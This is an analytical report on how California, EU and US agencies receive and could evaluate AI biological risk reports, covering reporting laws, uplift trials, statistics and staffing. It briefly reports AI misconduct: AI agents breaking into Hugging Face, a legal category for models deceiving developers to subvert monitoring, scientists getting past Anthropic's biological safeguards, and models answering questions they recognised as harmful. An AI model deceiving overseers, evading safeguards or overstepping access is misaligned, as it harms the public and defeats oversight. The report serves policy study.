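# Can the agencies that receive AI biological risk reports evaluate them and act on them?

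## Which AI biological findings are reported to governments, and to whom?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they now share some of their findings with governments. California and the European Union require certain filings by law, and several American companies have agreed to let a federal center test their models before release. An AI biological risk report is any incident report, risk assessment, summary of a risk assessment, or set of test results that a developer gives a government about how its model could help cause biological harm.

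Three government bodies are the main recipients. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Since October 2026 it has also been abbreviated CAISSI, for instance in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the state's response to disasters. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. None of the three is a health agency or a biodefense agency, which works to prevent, detect or respond to deliberate biological attacks. A warning could therefore arrive on time and in the right form at an office where nobody can judge whether it is serious.

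Whether an agency can evaluate a report and act on it depends first on what the report contains. Developers learn about biological risk mostly from tests. In red-team tests, experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Uplift tests measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. Both kinds of test produce findings about what could happen, but reporting laws mostly apply to events that have already happened. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis (*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, 2026).

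Suppose a large developer tests a model six weeks before its planned release. People with no training in biology do much better at weapons-related tasks with the model than without it, but nobody has been harmed. The wording of a few legal texts determines whether the developer must report this result to a government and, if so, which one.

### California

California's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, and others only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

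The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of the ways the statute lists. The most important for biology is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The list also includes evading the control of its developer or user, and carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

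Under the statute, information that a model outputs does not create a catastrophic risk if anyone could find it in substantially similar form in a source other than an AI model. This is a rough legal version of uplift, since a model that only repeats a textbook falls outside the law. The developer initially decides whether the model's answers go further than the open literature.

The second definition decides what a developer must report. A critical safety incident is any of these events:

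- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

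Only deception of the developer can qualify without harm to anyone, and it has no particular connection with biology. An AI-assisted biological attack would normally have to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. The text does not settle how large the attack would have to be, and a developer's lawyers could defend either of two readings. If a catastrophic risk "materializes" only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, an attack that put a dozen people in hospital would not qualify. Under the other reading, any harm that flows from a risk of that size would qualify, even if the attacker mostly failed.

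The state has already applied the threshold in a case outside biology. It said that the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A developer has 15 days from discovering a qualifying event to report it to Cal OES. Under the statute, the report need only give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It need not include test data, transcripts or a scientific account of the hazard, although the developer may amend it later. Cal OES can also designate an equivalent federal reporting rule, and a developer may then comply by following that rule, even if it sends nothing to California.

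If such an incident threatens to kill or badly injure someone imminently, the developer has only 24 hours to disclose it. The statute requires disclosure to "an authority" that suits the nature of the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It names no single recipient, although a summary by the think tank Brookings says this notice goes to Cal OES. The flexibility may be sensible for a biological emergency, since telling the police or the FBI could bring a faster response than filing through a reporting portal. But the developer has to work out who the right authority is within a day, and Cal OES may learn of the emergency up to two weeks after another authority does.

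The 24-hour rule is further limited to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a developer found a customer planning a biological attack and nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 would not seem to require the developer to tell anyone. The developer might well call the FBI anyway, and other laws might apply.

SB 53 requires one confidential filing, the internal-use summary, even when no harm has occurred. Large frontier developers use their newest models internally, often before release, and must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives Cal OES written notice of another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs these summaries and the incident reports to the same online portal. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff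 with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

The statute sets no minimum content for a summary, so the developer decides how much biology to include. The only internal danger the statute singles out, in its rules on what a developer's safety framework must cover, is a model that gets around oversight. Concerns about biological misuse are usually about outsiders who will have the model after release. A developer could reasonably leave out novice uplift because it thinks the danger is small while only its own staff can use the model. Another could include it because an employee might misuse the model or a thief might take it.

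A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer posts the report on its website, where Cal OES can read it, but does not file it with the agency. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it can reasonably redact details of biological tests on public safety grounds. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no express right to see that text.

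SB 53 separately protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so they can report it before anyone is hurt. The protection does not require them to report.

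New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so California's definitions matter beyond the state. Even people who like California's law, SB 53, disagree about whether those definitions lead to enough reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, calls the law a critical first step but lists ensuring the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents among the state's remaining tasks.

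### The European Union

The EU has one channel for incident reports and another for a long technical document about each new model. The two differ greatly in value for biology.

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are roughly the most capable models, whose effects on public health, safety or society could spread at scale. Providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and inform national authorities where appropriate. This wording took effect on August 2, 2025. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act.

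"Serious incident" again means harm. According to the law firm CMS, the incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, likewise states that the duty to report arises when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident. The threshold is still far lower than California's, because one death or serious injury is enough.

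The details of serious incident reporting under Article 55 come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. On November 4, 2025, the Commission added a reporting template whose fields follow the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents adds little because it was written for a separate duty on high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes Article 55 (European Commission, 2025).

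The code sets four deadlines for the first report, all counted from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer has two days if the model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of the model's weights. It has 10 days if the model led to a death, and 15 if it led to serious harm to someone's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must report if it suspects the causal link "with reasonable likelihood", even without proof.

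These deadlines suit biology poorly. The longest would apply to an attack that made people gravely ill without killing anyone, and the next longest to a fatal attack, unless it also crippled a hospital system or other critical infrastructure. Developers would have to report the theft of a model to the AI Office sooner than a poisoning. The code has no counterpart to California's 24-hour notice. The EU report is much fuller, however. The first version must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's part in it, the developer's response, and anything the developer recommends that the authorities do. Those recommendations could be valuable to an office with few biologists, though they come from the company whose model is in question.

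Further reports are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of its resolution. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says one would expect the template to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template has none. Without that field, reports would be harder to sort by urgency.

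A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, does not require its own incident report. Developers can include it as supporting data in a report on an actual incident, and it can oblige them to revise the model report, the other document that the AI Office receives.

Governments are most likely to receive biological findings in full through the model report. Developers that have signed the code must give the AI Office a report on each new model's systemic risks and safeguards by the time they place the model on the EU market. CBRN risk is one of four systemic risks that every signatory must examine, and the code's description of it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A finding of marked uplift for novices closely fits that description.

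In its report, a signatory must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. It must supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the evaluations, and compare the scores with human baselines where those exist. It must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. A reader with the right training could form an independent view from this report, but not from California's short and plain statement.

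A developer acting in good faith may deliver the model report up to 15 business days late to avoid delaying a release, provided it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must contain the justification for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not contain the test results. The AI Office could therefore receive the company's conclusion on the day of release and the evidence for it three weeks later, when the model is already in use.

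Signatories must submit the report unredacted unless national security laws that bind them require redactions. An American developer's biological results are among the most likely to fall under that exception, particularly if they come from classified work with the US government. Smaller companies may also give less detail.

After release, a developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the original justification no longer holds, and must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models, it must send an update every six months regardless, unless the model has not changed or another listed exception applies.

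These requirements apply only to signatories. A developer that has not signed is still bound by Article 55, so it must evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and show the Commission an adequate alternative way of complying. The article does not explicitly require it to send a model report. The Commission can request information and access to a model, but only since August 2, 2026, when its enforcement powers were due to begin, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

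### The US Commerce Department

Developers make no comparable filing to the U.S. government. A 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to collect red-team results from developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reporting is now voluntary. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced CAISI, tasked the center with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on risks including biosecurity.

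In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This is important for biology because evaluators learn little from a model that refuses every dangerous question about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

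CAISI therefore has an advantage over the other recipients because it can produce findings itself without waiting for a company to send them. But what the federal government learns depends on which companies have signed agreements, which models they provide and what CAISI chooses to test. The announcement says the agreements support information-sharing but does not specify which of their own results developers must share, or when.

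A newer federal framework, which the White House finalized in August 2026, has not visibly changed this for biology. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme for testing hacking capabilities. A month after finalizing it, the government had still not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

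### The invented finding, from test to release

If a developer finds uplift six weeks before release, no government is legally entitled to the result that day. The finding is not a critical safety incident in California, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. Nor is it a serious incident in the EU, again because nobody has been harmed, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, excludes the testing of models before they reach the market. If the developer has an agreement with CAISI, federal evaluators may be testing the same model that week and may find the uplift themselves. The developer may also tell them, but no statute requires it to.

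The EU AI Office could get a hint of the new result before the model is released. Signatories of the EU code keep a safety framework that sets out tiers of risk and estimates when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. If the result leads the company to revise its framework, it must give the AI Office access to the revised version within five business days of its approval. But a framework describes processes at a high level, and the company does not have to include the result in it.

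If the company's own staff are already using the model, the next internal-use summary to Cal OES may mention the finding. That depends on whether the company counts novice uplift as a risk of internal use, and on when the next summary is due. If summaries are due every three months, the next one could easily come after the model's release.

The company must report the finding when it releases the model. If it has signed the EU code and places the model on the EU market, it must include the uplift result in its model report, along with the method, scores and samples. Even if it has added safeguards that reduce the risk, it must still show the AI Office what the model can do when its capabilities are fully elicited. In California, the company summarizes the same result in its public transparency report, perhaps with redactions. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic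 risk, other than reasonable ones made in good faith, so the company could not write that it had found nothing. It could write a short paragraph saying that it had found elevated capability and that its safeguards were adequate.

Suppose the result alarms the company so much that it cancels the release and keeps the model for its own researchers. The company then doesn't have to file the EU model report, which depends on placing the model on the market, or California's transparency report, which depends on deploying it. The internal-use summary is the only document these laws might still require, and it might not mention biology. The reporting rules can therefore yield the least information about models that companies consider too dangerous to release. Such a model could still be stolen, and a rival might be a few months from building an equally capable one.

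If the company instead releases the model and someone uses it to make people ill, the EU's 15-day reporting period starts once the company suspects that its model was involved in even one serious case. In California, the company might have no duty to report until there were more than 50 casualties.

| Recipient | Document | Trigger | Deadline | Likely biological content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Critical safety incident report | Harm from a catastrophic risk, or another listed event | 15 days from discovery | Brief account of an attack or accident that has already done harm |
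| An appropriate authority, not necessarily Cal OES | Urgent disclosure under SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | Warning of a continuing danger |
| Cal OES | Internal-use summary | Large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Uplift findings, if the developer includes them |
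| EU AI Office | Serious incident report | Death, serious harm to health or another listed harm, with the model's involvement known or reasonably suspected | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Account of harm, victims and the model's role; usually the 10- or 15-day deadline |
| EU AI Office | Model report, from signatories of the code | Placing a model on the EU market; later changes in risk | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | CBRN test results, sample outputs and safeguards |
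| CAISI | Test results | Voluntary agreement | None in law | Government tests of models, sometimes with safeguards removed |

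## What does it take to judge a biological risk report?

Suppose the developer that found uplift six weeks before release sends its full results to a government. The official who reads them must determine what the developer tested and on whom, what it compared the results with, whether the task represents a real obstacle to causing harm, whether the model's safeguards were on, who could exploit the result, and how urgent the matter is. Answering these questions requires expertise in laboratory biology, trial statistics, machine learning and threat intelligence (who is seeking biological weapons and how capable they are). One person rarely has all of these skills.

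### The model, the participants and the comparison

Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the version they test may differ from the one they release. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a public account of a model's testing and safeguards) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. In the summary, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version. Two pages later, it states that it used several versions and that some scores come from an earlier one with safeguards removed. Anthropic considers the earlier version representative of the final one, and it may well be. But a reader who knows machine learning would notice the contradiction and ask what changed between the two versions.

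"Novice" is a loose term too. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied people using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They accepted anyone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and half of their 153 participants came from biological fields. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people, most of whom had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Someone with no scientific education might get less out of a model than either group.

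Uplift is a difference, so it also depends on what the comparison group had. In both trials, that group had the internet without AI, which is roughly the comparison SB 53 uses. Developers often compare a new model with their previous one instead, as Anthropic does when it reports "modest capability gains" for Mythos 5.1. Even if each gain is modest, the total gain over a search engine can keep growing, and an official who reads only the latest report would miss that.

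Comparisons with experts need the same care. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI models outscored experts working without them on three of four question sets. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a reader should check how long the novices had before giving the result much weight.

### Whether the task is a real obstacle

AI models now answer many biology questions better than specialists. According to METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But someone who wants to cause harm has to succeed at the laboratory work, and a written test cannot measure how much a model helps with that.

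Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this question, from June to August 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They had goals for five tasks but no protocols or human guidance. Together, the tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

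Few people completed the three core tasks, whether they had AI models (four of 77, or 5.2%) or not (five of 76, or 6.6%). People with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them kept cells growing (68.8% against 55.3%). Both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Zhang and colleagues tested participants on computer tasks and got a very different result. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests from both trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. But models can also do much worse when computer tasks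 are made harder. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of a common biology benchmark, than on the original, because its questions require open answers and more realistic work with files and sources.

Lack of hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge, may explain only part of why novices failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, which needed only a computer, and then assemble them. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 finished the task, so bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method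 that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. An official who concluded in February 2026 that the trial proved there was a lasting physical barrier would have had good reason to reconsider by November.

Biologists still disagree about how high the barrier to misuse is. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says that AI-generated biological designs may not work at all. An agency needs someone with bench experience to decide which of these points applies to the task in a given report.

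### Safeguards, attackers and urgency

An official needs test results both with safeguards on and with safeguards off, and has to know which is which. Results with safeguards off apply to people who steal the model or get past its refusals, while results with safeguards on apply to ordinary customers. Hong and colleagues switched off the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues' participants worked with safeguards in place, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

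When a model refuses a task, it can also look as if it is unable to do it. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on one set of tasks, they scored each refusal as zero. Anthropic found that even its version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of the dangerous tasks. It takes machine learning experience to tell whether the tests showed everything the model could do.

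A result can be alarming or irrelevant depending on the kind of attacker being considered. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. A METR researcher helped run the laboratory trial, and METR warns that the trial directly covered only novices and that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to design and run.

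Evidence of misuse can also be hard to judge because legitimate researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, but it did not assert that they intended harm. Chat logs alone may not show what such users intended. An analyst with a security clearance could check whether they or their institutions have links to a weapons program, which most biologists and statisticians could not do.

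How urgent a report is depends partly on whether the developer can reverse its decision. METR argues that a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten its safeguards. That reasoning fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. It also fails if intelligence agencies already know of a group that is trying to do what the model makes easier.

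| Question | Main skills | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer test, and on whom? | Machine learning, trial statistics | No |
| What was the comparison? | Trial statistics | No |
| Does the task stand for a real obstacle? | Laboratory biology | Only for secret knowledge of weapons programs |
| Were safeguards on? | Machine learning | No |
| Who could exploit the result? | Threat intelligence | Yes |
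| How urgent is it? | Threat intelligence, machine learning | Yes for known plots, no for release plans and safeguards |

If a developer's results come from classified work with a government, the reader may need a clearance for every row.

### The same gain in a small trial and a large one

The invented finding could come from a trial in which the developer recruits 40 novices and randomly gives half of them the model. Three of the 20 without it complete the task (15%), compared with seven of the 20 with it (35%), a gain of 20 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is √(0.15 × 0.85/20 + 0.35 × 0.65/20), or about 13 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from about −6 to +46 points. The data are therefore consistent with the model slightly lowering novices' success rate or raising it to about four times what it was.

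With 100 people per arm and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 6 points and the interval narrows to between 8 and 32 points. The last two rows of the table give the approximate chance that the true gain exceeds a given size, for an official who began with no view about how large the gain was.

| | 20 per arm | 100 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without and with the model | 3 and 7 | 15 and 35 |
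| Gain | 20 points | 20 points |
| 95% interval | −6 to +46 | +8 to +32 |
| Chance that the true gain exceeds 5 points | 87% | Over 99% |
| Chance that it exceeds 35 points | 13% | Under 1% |

The developer could truthfully write that the small trial found no statistically significant uplift. An official without statistical training might read this as "no uplift" and close the file, even though the model probably helped. The best guess from either trial is a gain of 20 points, and the larger trial mainly rules out the extremes.

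The right next step depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Strict safeguards and limited access for the first few months are a fairly small burden, and the developer can lift them later, so the small trial is enough to justify asking for them. Blocking the release is a much bigger step, and an official could reasonably want stronger evidence first. But a larger trial would probably not finish in the six weeks before release, so the official will have to decide using the results from the 40 people.

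Earlier trials can help a little. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five of their tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. In the invented trial the ratio is 2.33, near the top of that range, so some of the apparent gain may be luck. But they tested models from mid-2025, and the invented developer is testing a newer one, which may help more.

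### How specialists misjudged the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues' trial was also too small, despite having nearly four times as many participants. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result, "no significant difference", is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference.

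Specialists had not expected such low success rates. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but mostly no special knowledge of viruses, came closer with 8% and 16%. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the two groups is uncertain. Still, an agency that hired one good virologist and nobody who understands trials might get advice that is confident but badly wrong.

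Respondents still disagreed about the danger after learning the results. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. People can accept the same trial result and disagree about what it means for an attack, and a government office will have to decide that for itself.

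### How developers word their conclusions

Developers' own verdicts are often tentative. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, and treats this one as though it does. It is more confident that the model does not cross CB-2, because the model's new ideas are weak, its strategic judgment is poor, and it makes mistakes that only experts would catch. Three months earlier, Anthropic had also concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An official who noted only that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 would miss this more worrying judgment.

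The evidence behind these verdicts can conflict. Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The card also includes results from a test of whether models can design DNA that evades suppliers' screening, but Anthropic doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work and plans to drop the test.

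Scores can also change when a test is updated. After Anthropic updated its version of a common virology test, the ranking of two older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. An official who compared successive reports without noticing the update could mistake the reversal for a change in the models.

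Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's November card for the next model in the series. Thirteen of 16 participants in a biological exercise thought they could not have completed it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross the higher threshold, but asks what number would have shown that it did. Officials should ask any developer the same question, preferably before the test, because a developer that picks the number afterward can always choose one its model did not reach.

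### Reading a report and rerunning its tests

Evaluating a report means checking the method, finding what is missing, questioning the developer and deciding how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Unlike replication, which means running the tests again, evaluation doesn't require laboratories or access to the model, provided the report is detailed enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard developed with 23 experts, sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests, partly so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were. An agency could use it as a checklist from the first day.

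Replication costs far more. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million but considers money the smaller problem. The trial took more than a year of dedicated work by a team of four, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running trials about every six months to check whether developers' quicker tests of each model can still be trusted. Rerunning an automated test is much easier for a body with machine learning staff and access to the model, such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. But rerunning a poor test would only confirm the score, not show that the test measures anything dangerous.

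Rodriguez and colleagues used an approach between these two. They found an error in the original account without running a new trial, by comparing what participants had requested with what they later used. They needed the underlying records to do this. The EU code's minimum of five sample inputs and outputs per test might have revealed some bad advice from the models, but not how many people acted on it. An agency that wants to check a surprising result should therefore be able to get the raw data, or at least ask detailed questions of whoever has it.

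An agency that receives these reports should at least be able to evaluate one before the model's release, or within days if the model is already public. It would be unreasonable to expect every agency to replicate the biological tests. Each agency needs a biologist with bench experience, a statistician who knows trials, a machine learning specialist and an intelligence analyst with a clearance, though they need not all be on its own staff. They must be able to work on the same report in the same week, and someone must be responsible for turning their answers into a decision.

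## Can the US Commerce Department judge these reports and act on them?

From October 2023 to January 2025, the Commerce Department had orders to collect results like the one in the invented case. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden told the department to require developers of the most powerful models to report what their red-team tests found. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

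The order generally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* puts the training of Evo 2, one of the largest specialized tools for designing proteins or genomes, at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. This is more than 20 times the lower threshold but only about 2% of the SB 53 threshold.

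In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recounts, and BIS never finalized the rule.

Under the proposed rule, a developer would have had to report novice uplift even if nobody had been hurt. Like California's quarterly summaries, the report might still have come after the model's release. It would have gone to export-control officials, who would have needed biologists to explain it.

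### CAISI's mandate

The U.S. Department of Commerce kept its body for testing AI models when Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but the department kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among CAISI's subjects. It told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and to develop testing methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The department did not define "demonstrable risks," and an official could argue that a 40-person trial with an uncertain result does not demonstrate one.

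The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including leading evaluations of frontier models for national security risks with agencies that know about biological risks. Hopkins, writing for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, warned that CAISI could not sustain dozens of costly biological tests and advised it to start with events that could cause a pandemic, work out which capabilities would make them more likely, and test for those capabilities.

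The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The renaming did not change the center's main work.

### The staff who would read a biological result

CAISI has a team for chemical and biological risks. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, lists the team's work as building benchmarks, running and interpreting evaluations, and testing models' computational abilities, such as designing biological molecules. The emphasis on computational abilities makes sense because Zhang and colleagues found large uplift on computer tasks, but it is less useful for judging whether a novice could carry out a procedure at a laboratory bench.

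In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* asked for biosecurity experts, computational and structural biologists, engineers, and measurement specialists. By September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring.

NIST also advertised for a lead biologist to design and run evaluations of language models, share findings with other agencies and advise CAISI's leaders. Applicants needed a year of specialized experience, which could include writing test questions, judging models' answers and writing analyses of the results. Someone with that background should be able to read a developer's report critically. But the experience could be in biosecurity, epidemiology or biotechnology, and it did not have to include laboratory work.

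It did require a current top secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, which would let the biologist check a finding against known threats. Few university virologists are likely to have this clearance, so the requirement probably excludes many of the people who know the laboratory work best.

| Skill needed | What NIST describes | What it does not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | A chemical and biological team and a post for a lead biologist | How many biologists it employs, whether they have bench experience, and whether it filled the post |
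| Trial statistics | A team that checks the validity of tests | Whether that team reviews biological trials |
| Machine learning | Teams for model capabilities, security and hacking | How many people each team has |
| Threat intelligence | A clearance for the lead biologist and partnerships with security agencies | Who compares a developer's findings with intelligence, and how quickly |

CAISI therefore has, at least on paper, most of the skills needed to evaluate a biological risk report. It is weakest in hands-on laboratory experience, but it could get help with that from another agency if it had an arrangement for doing so quickly.

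### Published tests

Few of the center's biological findings are public. In late 2024 its predecessor and the UK's AI safety institute published joint tests that included biological tasks, but the models they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, are now very old.

The closest recent publication is about chemistry. On October 28, 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it and the center announced in February 2025. It contains 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, on subjects such as designing molecules and planning their synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and doctoral-level reviewers checked them. According to FedScoop, Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often identified a question's potential harmful use but answered it anyway. They were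 no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

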